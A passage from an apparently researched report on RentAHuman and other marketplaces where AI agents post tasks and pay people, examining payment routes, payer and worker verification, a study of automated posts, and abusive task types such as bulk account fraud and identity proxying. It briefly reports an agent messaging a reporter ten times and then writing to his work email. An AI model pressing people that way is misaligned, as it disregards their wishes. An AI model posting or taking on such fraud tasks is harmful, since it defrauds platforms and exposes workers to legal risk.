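In the first week, workers had to connect a crypto wallet to get paid. The Hindustan Times reporter found that agents could pay only in bitcoin or ether, while The Decoder described payment in dollar-pegged tokens. The site may have changed between the two reports, or one of them may be wrong about the token. Either way, the money went from wallet to wallet without passing through a bank.

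RentAHuman then added bank payouts through Stripe, which at first produced errors, as WIRED reported. By late February, TopAIHubs' *What is RentAHuman.ai*, an entry in an online AI tools directory, described workers setting up accounts with Stripe Connect, which platforms use to pay other people. In March, Becher listed crypto, Stripe and platform credits as payout options. In July, JURIST's lawyer described settlement through ordinary card and bank-transfer systems and did not mention crypto.

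The evidence does not show that RentAHuman has dropped crypto. According to the package listing, workers' profiles can still include crypto wallet addresses, and an agent can retrieve them. The agent could therefore send tokens directly to the worker, who would then have no escrow and no administrator to appeal to. RentAHuman might also have no record of the payment.

Stripe verifies the identity of the people it pays, so the move to Stripe added a check that a wallet does not require. The move also made payment depend on where a worker lives. When JURIST's lawyer registered from Iran, the site told him that bounties were not available in his country, but RentAHuman cited no law. He calls this a nationality filter, though the message doesn't show whether the site blocked him for his nationality or his location. He argues that automated compliance checks of this kind block more people than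 sanctions require. His refused registration is one possible example, which is not enough to establish the general claim.

### What "verified" means

At launch, RentAHuman sold verified status to workers for $9.99 a month. The Hindustan Times reporter found that it required credit card details and came with a blue checkmark and a higher place in the listings. She does not mention an identity document. The card's issuer would normally know who the subscriber was, but an agent would learn from the checkmark only that the worker had paid.

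Becher still described the badge as a $9.99 subscription in March. According to Y Combinator's page, the company claimed monthly recurring revenue of $20,000 after two weeks, which would mean about 2,000 subscribers if all of it came from the badge. Yet API Evangelist's profile in July referred to more than 650,000 "verified humans". It is unlikely that so many people were paying for a badge, so "verified" probably means something else there, perhaps just registered.

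On its homepage, RentAHuman advises customers to check a worker's "profile verification" before choosing, but does not define the term. It could mean the paid badge, Stripe's identity check or a separate check by RentAHuman, and a customer would learn very different things from each. It is therefore unclear what the badge now means.

Posters can have badges too. Mehta and Deshkumar saw a "certified" badge on several of the tasks they considered problematic, so in February the badge was not a reliable sign of a legitimate customer. The package listing uses "verified" in another sense, for an agent's identity based on its key pair. A worker who reads that an agent is verified could easily think RentAHuman knows who owns it.

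### Who answers for the agent, and what it may ask

An AI agent has no legal identity, so an unpaid worker needs another party to hold responsible. JURIST's lawyer considers three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and RentAHuman. He points out that the site's wording, in which agents "hire" and "manage" people, leaves open which of them is responsible. He also says the terms may disclaim responsibility for what agents post, but he quotes no such clause. Neither the homepage nor the package listing names a responsible party.

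Pairing would be a natural point for the operator to accept responsibility, since the operator enters a code, but the package listing describes the code only as a way to link an agent with an operator and deliver its API key. If an agent registers itself, there may be nobody on the payer's side to accept responsibility.

On RentAHuman's homepage, customers can choose one of its example tasks "or post anything". The package listing sets some restrictions. Posters who collect photographs, videos or documents must include wording about consent. Ordinary agents cannot create the continuing data-collection programmes that RentAHuman runs with partners, and workers must join those through a separate device check on the website. The company can therefore restrict certain tasks to certain accounts, but these rules do not list harmful tasks that it forbids.

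Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that moderation appeared to be absent in February. Tasks that openly asked workers to create up to 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed online for their full duration. However, the researchers collected their data during the site's first three weeks, from a public feed that leaves out hidden and deleted tasks, so they could not count what RentAHuman had removed. The company may have removed some tasks, but letting such obvious abuse through was still a serious failing.

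### Payer checks by route

The table shows how the three grades apply to RentAHuman. None of the sources describes RentAHuman or Stripe directly checking the person who pays.

| Route | Payer check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Card, agent paired with an operator's account | Indirect, if the card issuer identified the cardholder | Pkg Stats describes the procedure. JURIST's lawyer saw card payment offered. |
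| Card, self-registered agent | Indirect on the same condition, if RentAHuman lets the agent pay | Documents alone, which disagree about the agent's permissions |
| Enterprise account that pays after the work | Unknown. RentAHuman needs someone to bill, but the listing does not describe how it checks them. | Documents alone |
| USDC in escrow, paired agent | Indirect if an exchange identified the buyer of the tokens; otherwise unknown, because the operator's account may require more than a login | One third-party profile |
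| USDC in escrow, self-registered agent | Unknown. With tokens from an unidentified source, there would be no payer check if RentAHuman allows this route. | One third-party profile, which does not cover this case |
| Tokens sent directly to a worker's wallet | Indirect or none, depending on where the tokens came from | Inferred from the wallet addresses on workers' profiles |

First-hand evidence about RentAHuman comes mostly from the worker's side. The Hindustan Times reporter registered, JURIST's lawyer ran into the country restriction, and one of the two researchers submitted proof of a completed task. On the payer's side, Mehta and Deshkumar confirmed that tasks arrived through the API and MCP, but unfunded tasks can also appear on the site. The evidence for self-registration, pairing, USDC escrow, spending caps, automatic release and disputes comes only from documents.

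## Who posts and who gets paid on RentAHuman: the measurements

RentAHuman's documents explain how an agent could hire someone, but not how often agents do. Mehta and Deshkumar made the first attempt to measure this. On February 20, 2026, they downloaded all 303 tasks that the site's public feed returned without a login. The tasks had been posted since February 5, more than half of them in the first five days, so the sample mostly reflects the launch period, when many people were trying the site out of curiosity.

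### Ninety-nine automated posts

The researchers sorted the tasks by account prefix. Of the 303 tasks, 47 came through MCP, 52 through the API and 204 through the website. The first two channels are meant for software and together account for 99 tasks, or 32.7%. Mehta and Deshkumar call this share a lower bound because automated browsers count as website users.

The 99 tasks came from 10 MCP accounts and 18 API keys, and five of these accounts posted 49 of the tasks. The 28 accounts may not represent 28 agents, since one agent can hold several accounts and a person can post through the API with a short script that contains no AI model. After the first five days, the share from the two channels fell to 24.3%, so early experimenters probably account for a good part of the total.

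Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three further signs of automation. The first was timing. The median gap between consecutive posts was 240 seconds for those made through MCP or the API and 2,021 seconds for those made on the website, even though the website had twice as many posts. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is too fast for someone typing out each task, but a person could have written all 20 in advance and used a script to post them.

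The second sign was that 55 groups of tasks had nearly identical titles. This is weaker evidence, because people copy and paste too.

The third was the address to which workers had to send their results. One system, GroundAssist, posted seven tasks through the API that asked workers to phone a library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address, where software could collect it. Some of these were "localhost" addresses, which always refer to the computer that opens them. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that a program on the poster's machine inserted its own address, and it does suggest that no person read the post carefully. But a worker who followed such a link would have reached their own computer, so at least part of this supposedly closed loop could not have worked.

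Together, these signs make it likely that software sent many of the 99 posts, but they don't show whether an AI model decided to post them. The posts most likely to have been an AI model's decision come from a few MCP accounts and read as if an agent wrote them. One account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained that it needed a body. Another, "Clawdia", wanted someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. An agent could have thought of either task, but its owner could also have made it up as a joke.

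### What workers could see

Workers had much less information than the researchers. Each task has a public field for the type of poster, and in 300 of the 303 tasks it was "human". According to Mehta and Deshkumar, this includes all 99 posts from the MCP and API channels, though elsewhere they describe one API account, "OmegaAI Bot", as labelled "other", so the true number may be slightly lower. A worker who relied on the field would have concluded that almost every customer was a person. Display names were no more reliable, because posters could change them at will.

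By the end of May, the field had become more varied. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 posts on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements, offers of services and posts that asked for no human action left 779 tasks. Of these, 676 were labeled "human", 72 had a label that named an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other".

The agent shares of a third in February and 9% in May can't be compared directly because the two studies counted different things. Mehta and Deshkumar recorded how a task reached the site, while YeckehZaare recorded how the poster or the platform labelled it. Under YeckehZaare's method, the February sample would have contained almost no agents. The increase in agent labels by May could mean that more agents had arrived, that more posters had begun to declare them, or that RentAHuman had changed how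 it fills in the field.

The May labels are also concentrated among a few posters, with only 20 display names behind the 72 tasks. YeckehZaare's figures imply that one name posted 36 of them, plus another 13 tasks labelled "human". Either different posters shared this name or the same poster used both labels. If the same poster used both, the label is weak evidence of who was in charge.

Among tasks with an agent or bot label, 75% required action in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled "human". This fits the idea that agents need people for physical work, but YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses because so few posters posted the agent and bot tasks and the labels are unverified.

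RentAHuman's founder, Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks, and that the company tells agents and humans apart by how they identify themselves. RentAHuman may have other evidence, such as the account prefixes, but by his account its public distinction relies on self-reports.

### Prices and abusive tasks

In February, the median price was $25, after Mehta and Deshkumar left out two joke offers of about a million dollars each. The other prices ranged from $1 to $1,000, and more than a third were under $10.

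These prices are per worker, and one post can offer many places. The most a poster can end up owing is therefore:

maximum cost = price per worker × number of places

A task with 100 places that pay $12 each can cost up to $1,200, and one with 500 places that pay $1 each can cost up to $500. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places, many of them in a few social media campaigns.

Mehta and Deshkumar independently read all 303 tasks and marked those that seemed relevant to security. They then sorted the marked tasks into six classes of abuse.

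| Class | Tasks | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email and phone accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as another person in job interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Taking photographs of a glacier with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with 500 places |
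| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | A request for workers with telecom and security skills |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a crypto exchange through the poster's referral link |

Some of these tasks are plainly abusive. One offered $150 in crypto for each verified account on a financial platform and attracted 35 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar compare it to recruiting money mules, people who let others move money through their accounts. Such accounts would also undermine an indirect payer check, because the financial company would have the name of the worker who opened the account but might know nothing about the person using it.

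The largest class is the least convincing, because seven of its 12 tasks are GroundAssist's calls about a library's opening hours. The researchers argue that a harmless question can serve a harmful plan that the worker can't see. That's true, but it's true of almost any errand, such as collecting a parcel. A better example from the same class is a request for a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

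Agents were not clearly responsible for the worst tasks either. The paper excerpts posts about bulk email accounts and job interviews, and both came through the website, which suggests that a person wrote them. But the five referral tasks all came through the API or MCP.

#### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening could have caught these tasks. They wrote seven rules to detect obvious signals, such as wording about opening accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, or a very low price combined with very many places. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks. By their count, 51 of these were abusive and one was harmless.

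This result probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks, then tested them on the same tasks. This order let them fit the rules to cases they already knew, although they present it as a safeguard against circularity. When the rules caught two borderline tasks, the researchers reviewed them and counted them as abuse. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false alarms. A fair trial would apply the same rules to tasks that nobody had seen when the rules were written.

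### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the paper's numbers contradict each other, and some of the contradictions affect its conclusions.

The most serious discrepancy is in the number of abusive tasks. The six classes contain 35 tasks, or 33 if the two tasks placed in two classes are counted only once. The rules supposedly caught 51 abusive tasks, but the paper does not explain what kind of abuse the others involved. The rule about low prices and many places is credited with 34 correct flags by itself, but five of the 35 classified tasks belong to classes in which no task offered more than one place, so the rule could have caught at most 30. If only the classified tasks were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms.

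The measure of agreement between the two researchers has a similar problem. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for whether a task was relevant to security and 0.81 for its class. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers disagreed on 24 of the 303 tasks in the first round, so they agreed on 92.1%. If each marked about one task in six, chance agreement would be around 71.6% and kappa about 0.72, which would still be respectable. With 24 disagreements, kappa could not exceed about 0.84 whatever share they marked, but they report 0.86.

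The text gives 50,953 applications, while a table gives 29,953. The table is more believable because its three channels add up to its total and its percentages are correct. The two figures share their last three digits, so the larger may be a typo. By either figure, workers greatly outnumbered jobs, with a median of 29 applications per task.

The number of filled places matters more because it is the study's closest measure of how many people were hired. The text reports that 295 of 12,049 places were filled, about 2.4%, but the table gives a fill rate of 0.8%. The text also reports that 97.4% of tasks were at least partly filled, a figure apparently reached by dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 tasks. That can't be right, since 168 of the tasks were still open and another 50 had been cancelled.

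Even the number of errands is uncertain. The paper counts 14 tasks that required a worker to be in a particular place and gives this as 8.3% of the total, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6%, and 8.3% would be 25 tasks.

Two more errors affect the paper's headline numbers. The abstract gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all tasks, and the medians for the six classes run from $1 to $60. The paper also explains the "12,049 total bounties" on RentAHuman's homepage both as the number of places in its sample and as the number in the site's entire history. Both can be true only if the sample contained every place the site had ever offered.

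The count by channel holds despite these problems, because it depends on prefixes that anyone with the data could check, and its parts add up to 303. The finding that the public label did not identify automated posters also holds. It is also clear that the site had some seriously abusive tasks and that very few advertised places were filled, whether the rate was 0.8% or 2.4%. The total share of abuse and the accuracy of the screening rules are much less certain.

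### Work without pay

Escrow does not help a worker who does the job as part of the application. Mehta and Deshkumar call this weakness "engage-then-ghost". Parcel pickups are less exposed because the customer doesn't have the parcel until a worker hands it over.

The researchers' evidence is their one unpaid Instagram job and the finding that 35 of the 37 tasks marked "completed" had no filled places. They conclude that the practice is widespread and that posters exploit it systematically.

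The 35 tasks show that "completed" did not reliably mean that somebody had been hired, but the data do not show that workers were cheated. A poster might have marked a task as completed because it no longer needed anyone, or because they had found someone elsewhere or paid a worker outside the platform. The site's counter might also have been faulty during its first weeks. To show cheating, the researchers would need to know what the applicants had already done, and the public feed does not include this.

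Some posters apparently offered jobs whose stated terms left some workers unpaid. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes the site's most heavily promoted job, holding a sign in public, as a contest that paid only three participants. This is a single report from a minor site.

#### Reporters who looked for work

Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried to earn money on RentAHuman in February. According to Wilkins's article *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* on the technology site Futurism, Rogers first offered his time at $20 an hour, well below the site's default of $50, and received no messages. He then lowered his rate to $5 and still received none.

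He had slightly more success when he applied for posted tasks. He never heard back about one that offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it. Another offered $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic, and the poster accepted him almost immediately. He stopped replying when he learned the delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI start-up. The agent that handled the task sent him ten follow-up messages within a day and then wrote to his work email address.

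The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes the journalist's last attempt, a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting place during the ride and then told him the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing.

Rogers's experience is better evidence of how hard it was to find real work than of whether RentAHuman paid. He did not complete any job he had been accepted for, so the payment system never had to release money to him. The Hindustan Times reporter applied to tell an agent what cheese tastes like and had not been hired when she published her article.

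RentAHuman had far more workers than its available tasks required. In the site's first days, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's own figures of more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or roughly 1,000 workers per agent. Even so, Gadget Review found that a $40 task to collect a package from a San Francisco post office had attracted 30 applicants and was still unfinished after two days.

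### Payments that people reported

Some workers seem to have been paid. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reproduces a February 5 post in which a user wrote, "I got paid." Gadget Review reports that Pierre Vannier, the head of an AI start-up, was paid for checking some API keys. Neither report establishes who was behind the payment, and Gadget Review suggests that people may have been posting tasks as marketing.

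The clearest case came in October, when someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé found that the customer was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to test the platform, so the sign was false, at least in the ordinary sense. Because the customer writes the sign, photographs of similar signs in other cities are poor evidence that an agent hired anyone.

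Pérez Colomé also describes a task in Porto that paid €9 for a video of someone walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes. Somebody did it, but the post gave no reason for the task. An agent or another artist might have ordered it.

A job from March looks more like an agent paying a person. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, describes an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and was hiring someone to release a lobster into the sea. Its human handlers said the agent came up with the idea itself, emailed some of the roughly 70 candidates and chose a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico. He posted photographs of the lobster and its release, and later underwater footage.

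The agent then announced that $270 had left escrow. The worker wrote that he had spent two days on the job and had not been paid. The handlers told Wilkins that they had sent the money but that something might have gone wrong, because the platform "barely works for human users". Wilkins could not find out whether the worker ever received it. The only evidence that the money had left escrow came from the payer's side, and its release would not show that it had reached the worker.

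People were also more involved than the agent's public messages suggested. The agent may have chosen the worker, but it could not see photographs or video, so it relied on its handlers' descriptions of the evidence to check whether he had done the work. When they told it that the footage did not show the moment of release, it complained to the worker. The handlers also said they had stepped in a few times to make sure candidates would look after the lobster.

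The agent's handlers used the name "Quiet Operator" and remained anonymous, though they spoke to a journalist about it. The worker had no named person to pursue for the $270, so for him this was close to dealing with an agent that had no owner.

Neither of the two studies and none of the reporters cited here documented a payment by an agent with no human behind it. The studies could not have, because they observed public posts and not payments. An investigator would need the account records and the source of the money, and would have to show that neither led to an operator. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, cites an investigation by Eva Wolfangel of the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and dismisses the whole story of agents hiring people as untrue. That claim is second-hand and too sweeping, since software clearly posted tasks and at least one agent's handlers describe it choosing a worker.

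## Other services built for agents to pay people

Payman, a US start-up that dates its founding to April 2024, set out to let AI pay people almost two years before RentAHuman opened. Several smaller services now offer something similar. Some only send money to people the payer has already found, while others are marketplaces where an agent can also look for a worker. One service asks a company for its ownership details before the company can pay anyone, while another asks an agent only for a display name.

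### Which services still operate

Of the marketplaces, Ceki, where agents hire specialists by the hour, has the best evidence that it is operating. Glama's directory entry, *mcp-server*, listed Ceki's MCP server as healthy and available throughout the previous 24 hours. An agent could therefore connect to it, but this doesn't show that anyone was hired or paid.

Human Pages, a marketplace for work such as app testing and photography, also seems active. Its set-up notes list 36 tools for agents, while PolicyLayer's *Humanpages Tools* lists 40, including some for escrow disputes that are missing from the notes. The longer list is probably newer. RentHuman, the Russian service whose agents can approve, return or reject work, publishes instructions for new customers, but no one outside the company has confirmed them.

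The status of KlawWorker is less certain. KlawWorker's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) are dated January 3, 2026, a month before RentAHuman opened, but terms can go online before a service has any customers and stay there after it has lost them. One clause gives the company's name as "Keyworker", so the terms may not have had much scrutiny. RentAPerson has detailed instructions for agents, but these don't show whether the site has customers. Glama listed Pay Humans' server as "Unhealthy".

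Talentir and Payman, the companies behind the two payout tools, are both still in business. Talentir, which makes the PayAHuman add-on, also handles payouts for viral.app and Creally, two platforms whose customers pay online creators. This is good evidence that Talentir moves money, but not that agents use PayAHuman. Payman now sells mainly to banks.

### Payouts without a marketplace

Payman's chief executive, Tyllen Bicakcic, explained the company's change of direction in a May 2025 blog post, *Access over ownership*. The original idea of AI paying people was popular with people who wanted to get paid, and more than 100,000 had signed up. Developers were harder to attract because an agent that can pay needs bank partnerships, fraud controls and legal knowledge, which few developers have. Bicakcic also raised the more basic question of what an AI would pay a person to do.

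Payman first tried giving each agent its own wallet or bank account. Developers said they wanted their agents to use money in other people's accounts, not have accounts of their own. Payman therefore built a permission system that lets the account holder decide which wallets an agent can use, whom it can pay, what documents it needs before paying and how many people must approve a payment.

Two directories add details that the post does not confirm. Dupple describes daily caps and human approval for payments above a set amount. Futurepedia's *Payman* (2025) lists a marketplace where AI could find people for tasks, so Payman may once have offered more than payouts.

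Payman AI considers these controls necessary because conventional payment software is designed for clicks with predictable results, while an AI model controls when a tool is used and its behavior can vary from one time to the next. The company says developers feared that an agent would send somebody's money without good reason, and that some stopped building as a result.

Payman AI's current product runs inside banks. Its announcement with Middlesex Federal Savings, a Massachusetts bank, gives the example of a customer who asks to move $5,000 from savings to checking to pay a contractor. Payman AI says its software identifies the contractor, applies the customer's controls and the bank's compliance rules, and makes the payment. A person still gets paid, but the payer is now a bank customer, so the payer can be checked directly.

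Payman changed its design because of what developers wanted, and the change also made it possible to identify the payer. An agent with permission to use someone else's account is always linked to an account holder, while an agent with its own wallet may not be.

#### PayAHuman and its approval setting

PayAHuman is an add-on for OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers. The publisher's account name matches the name of Johannes Kares, whom The Manila Times (2025) identifies as Talentir's co-founder and chief technology officer. In the add-on's listing, Talentir tells agents they no longer have to wait for an "owner" to click a button.

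Payment is less independent than the listing suggests. Set-up starts with opening a Talentir business account, which supplies the agent's API key. According to Creally's *Set up payouts with Talentir*, someone must then complete the company's business verification, which requires information about the company and its ownership. If Talentir requires the same of PayAHuman's customers, it checks payers directly, and more strictly than any of the marketplaces do.

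Talentir's listing describes funding in USDC or EURC, a stablecoin tied to the euro. Creally's customers fund their wallets by bank transfer and cannot use cards. Talentir may offer different methods to different customers. Either way, the money is held in the account of a company that Talentir has some way to identify.

Chan explains in *PayAHuman* that the agent can send a payout to an email address or to an account on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. It does not need the recipient's bank details. The recipient then claims the money and picks a payment method, according to viral.app's *Talentir payout provider*. On viral.app, the payer pays a 3% fee on top of the payout, so a $40 payout costs $41.20. The recipient may also have to pay a fee for the chosen method.

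Whether a person reviews each payment depends on a setting. On Creally, any employee with access to payouts can create one, but only a member of the company's Talentir team can approve it. With PayAHuman, an agent can approve its own payouts if its API key has a separate permission. A security review of the *Pay a Human* listing on ClawHub, an add-on registry, advises against granting this permission unless strictly necessary and recommends the smallest possible daily allowance. It also criticizes the listing for encouraging autonomous spending. If a company ignores this advice, its agent could pay the wrong person even when the company itself has been fully identified.

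### What an agent needs to join a marketplace

Human Pages requires the least information from an agent opening an account. The agent must give a display name, but a contact email, website and description are optional. The account works immediately and allows 15 job offers and 5 public listings a day, free during the launch period.

An agent can earn a trust badge on Human Pages by showing that it controls a social media account, by posting a code there, or a wallet, by making a crypto payment. It can also prove that it controls a website by placing a file on it. These steps are optional, and the badge does not affect what the agent may do. Agents can exceed the daily limits on job offers and listings by paying 25 cents per offer and 50 cents per listing through x402, a protocol that lets software attach a stablecoin payment to a web request.

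RentAPerson's registration is similar. In the example in its *OpenClaw Agent Skill*, an agent sends its name, type, description and a contact email, and gets a key in reply. The site accepts up to ten registrations an hour from one IP address, which slows down mass registration but doesn't identify anybody.

On Ceki, an agent must give a name and an email address. Ceki's documents differ on when the agent gets its key and whether it must verify its email. In the tool list that Glama reproduces, the agent gets the key at once, and email verification is "optional" in one entry and "mandatory" in another. In Ceki's instructions, the agent gets the key only after returning a code sent by email. To search for specialists, the agent needs an active account, which can require a deposit as well as the code. An owner can connect the agent to their own account through a one-time link, but the tool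 list doesn't require this for hiring.

RentHuman is the only one of these marketplaces that describes a manual review. A customer requests an API key on the website, and the company approves it, usually within a day. RentHuman does not say what the reviewer checks, so the review doesn't establish that the company knows who its payers are.

KlawWorker requires a token from KlawKeeper, the group of services it belongs to, but its terms do not explain how to get one. The terms define requesters as "AI agents or their operators", so they can apply to an agent without anyone naming a person. They also make finished work the property of the hiring agent, although software cannot own anything.

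It is unclear how agents sign up for Pay Humans. The company advertises that they can register themselves through MCP, but none of the seven tools listed on its *payhumans-mcp* page creates an account, and that page directs users to the company's website for a key.

### How the money gets in, and what a $10 task costs

Most of these marketplaces accept cryptocurrency. RentHuman holds a balance in USDT on the Tron blockchain. KlawWorker accepts USDC, bitcoin and ether, and fixes the exchange rate when the agent posts the job. Ceki gives each agent a wallet with a deposit address and accepts several tokens on several blockchains.

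Ceki calls the agent's account a wallet, but it works like a custodial account. The agent has to request withdrawals from Ceki, which could presumably refuse, so the company has some power over the money. Even so, it may have only a name and an email address for the agent's operator.

Human Pages lets the agent and the worker choose the payment method. The agent can pay in USDC, ether or SOL (Solana's token), or through PayPal, Venmo, Cash App or a bank transfer. It then records what it paid. Human Pages checks crypto payments on the blockchain, and the worker confirms the others. The check on the payer is indirect for a bank transfer, and for a crypto payment it depends on where the agent got the tokens.

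Human API, a marketplace that started with audio data, instead pays verified contributors through Stripe Connect. As on CarbonSkills, this doesn't identify the buyer.

RentHuman publishes the clearest price. It adds 20% to the reward for each worker:

cost to the payer = reward × number of workers × 1.2

To give one worker a $10 reward through RentHuman, the payer needs $12 in USDT. RentHuman keeps $2, and the worker gets $10. Three workers at the same reward would cost $36. The fee is 20% of the reward, or 16.7% of what the payer spends, and the second figure is the one to compare with services that deduct their cut from the total. Collecting a parcel for a $40 reward would cost the payer $48 on RentHuman and $44 on CarbonSkills.

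Ceki and KlawWorker charge no commission. Ceki earns money in other ways, such as charging for searches and job posts. KlawWorker's terms include network fees on withdrawals and possible processing fees when an agent cancels a job before anyone has accepted it. Another service, MoltyCash, lets agents tip people or hire them in USDC and adds a 3% fee. Its instructions for one payment tool cap the total at $10, so the largest reward an agent could pay this way is about $9.70, which is enough for a small online task but well below the price of most errands.

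Two services don't explain where the money comes from. One, RentAPerson, gives a $45 delivery across San Francisco as its example. Its interface has a function to update a booking's "status or payment", but its instructions contain no steps for depositing or sending money. It may only be a place to find workers, with payment arranged elsewhere.

Pay Humans gives an agent $50 of free credit. The company does not specify how an agent adds more, or whether credit can fund a worker's pay. If it can, payments from the free credit come from Pay Humans itself, and tracing them would not identify the agent's operator.

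### Who releases it

On RentHuman, KlawWorker and Pay Humans, the agent's approval triggers payment. RentHuman pays from escrow as soon as the agent approves. If the agent cancels a task, RentHuman refunds the money for unfilled places.

KlawWorker gives the most detail on what happens when an agent and a worker disagree. The agent is supposed to review work within 72 hours. If it rejects the work, the worker can ask KlawWorker's staff to look at the job description, the result and the messages. The staff can then release, return or split the money. The terms do not specify what happens if the agent never replies, whereas RentAHuman and CarbonSkills pay the worker automatically in that case.

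KlawWorker also limits its liability to $100 or the fees a user has paid in the past three months, whichever is greater. Since it charges no platform fees, the limit will normally be $100. A worker who loses a $300 payment through KlawWorker's mistake could struggle to recover more than $100 of it.

On Human Pages, payment can come before the work. PolicyLayer lists a job's stages in order as pending, accepted, paid, submitted and completed. If the agent sends the money directly, the worker could take it and do nothing, a risk that escrow is meant to remove. Streaming payments reduce this risk because the agent pays continuously or in small regular transfers during the job, and can pause or stop paying if the work pauses or stops.

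The longer list of Human Pages tools includes escrow with independent arbitrators, whom agents can compare by fee and other details. The example fee in the list is 5%, which would be $2 on a $40 job. It isn't clear from the list who would pay it.

Ceki places the money in escrow when an agent books a specialist. Its instructions and tool list don't specify who releases it afterwards. Agents and other members of a contract can vote on corrections to a booking's details, which might affect payment, but this is not a rule for when the specialist gets paid.

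### What workers are asked to show

KlawWorker requires workers to be adults and sorts them into three tiers. The lowest tier requires a working email address, the middle tier requires a check that the worker is a live person but no formal KYC, and the highest tier requires government-issued ID. Agents can set a minimum tier for each job, and the company promises workers in higher tiers access to better-paid work.

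Human Pages shows agents a worker's humanity score from Gitcoin Passport, which estimates how likely an account is to belong to a real person. Agents can filter their searches by this score. The set-up notes do not require a score to get work, but workers without one could miss out on jobs if agents use the filter.

The other marketplaces give less detail about how they check workers. An agent on RentAPerson can look up whether a worker is "verified", and Pay Humans promises "verified human experts", but neither service explains what "verified" means. RentHuman and Ceki do not describe any identity check.

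### Comparison

| Service | Account and operator | Money in | Release | Worker checks | Payer check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payman, current product | Customer of a bank | Customer's bank account | Bank's and customer's rules, with human approval where they require it | Payer can restrict who gets paid | Direct | Company documents |
| PayAHuman | Talentir business account | USDC or EURC | Talentir team member, or the agent if it has permission | Recipient must claim the payout | Direct, if Talentir's usual business verification applies | Company listing; Creally on verification |
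| Human Pages | Display name; no operator required | Crypto, payment apps or bank transfer | Agent pays directly; later tools add escrow | Humanity score, apparently optional | Indirect or none, depending on the source of the money | Company documents |
| RentHuman | Company approves each customer; criteria unpublished | USDT | Agent | Unknown | Unknown | Company documents |
| Ceki | Name and email; link to an owner optional | Crypto | Escrow, with no stated release rule | Unknown | Indirect or none, depending on the source of the tokens | Company documents; a directory confirmed that the server responds |
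| KlawWorker | Token, with no explanation of who can get one | USDC, bitcoin or ether | Agent, or staff after an appeal | Email, live-person check or ID | Unknown | Terms |
| RentAPerson | Name and contact email in the example | Unknown | Unknown | "Verified", undefined | Unknown | Company instructions |
| Pay Humans | API key; documents disagree on how to get it | Free credits; otherwise unknown | Agent | "Verified", undefined | Unknown | Company documents |

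Human Pages and Ceki come closest to documenting a way for an agent to pay people without anyone checking the payer's identity. Their descriptions of registration show that an agent can join without an identified person, and both accept tokens. The payment would be equally anonymous only if the tokens came from a source that hadn't identified anyone. Neither company claims that its customers get tokens this way, and the documents contain no evidence that any agent has.

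### Do these services check workers more closely than payers?

The marketplaces usually offer more ways to check the worker than the agent. KlawWorker has three tiers of verification for workers and none for agents. A humanity score on Human Pages gives some evidence of whether the worker is a person, while an agent's badge shows only that the agent controls an account or a wallet.

But most of these checks are optional. A worker in KlawWorker's lowest tier has proved control of an email address, and an agent on Ceki has proved about as much. When an agent doesn't ask for more, the worker can be almost as anonymous as the agent.

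The payout tools have the opposite pattern. Talentir's partners say the paying company is verified, while the recipient can be anyone with an email address until they claim the money. At Payman's partner banks, the payer is a customer, but the contractor may bank elsewhere. Both companies work with bank accounts or verified businesses. A connection to a bank looks like a better guide to whether a service identifies the payer than its marketing claims about trust, but this conclusion is tentative because the table covers only eight services and relies heavily on their own documents.

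The companies' stated reasons help explain the difference. Human Pages and Ceki advertise quick registration, and Ceki also advertises that it requires no credit card, human approval or waiting. Payman emphasizes spending limits and approved payees because its customers worry about losing money. RentHuman tells payers that their funds stay in escrow until they approve the work. These features mainly benefit the payer, and none of the companies presents identifying the payer as a benefit to workers.

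The balance of supply and demand may also matter. Payman found it much easier to attract people who wanted to be paid than developers who wanted to pay them, and RentAHuman had about a thousand workers per agent in its first days. A marketplace with so few payers has little reason to make them pass an identity check.

In a simple dispute over $40, escrow mostly removes the worker's need to know who the payer is. The agent has already put up the money, and on KlawWorker a member of staff can award it to the worker without knowing who the operator is. The operator's identity matters much more if the task itself causes harm. KlawWorker prohibits fraud and money laundering and threatens to report offenders to the authorities, but it can't tell them whom to look for if all it has is an API token. Suspension also does little to deter offenders if they need only a new name to open another account.

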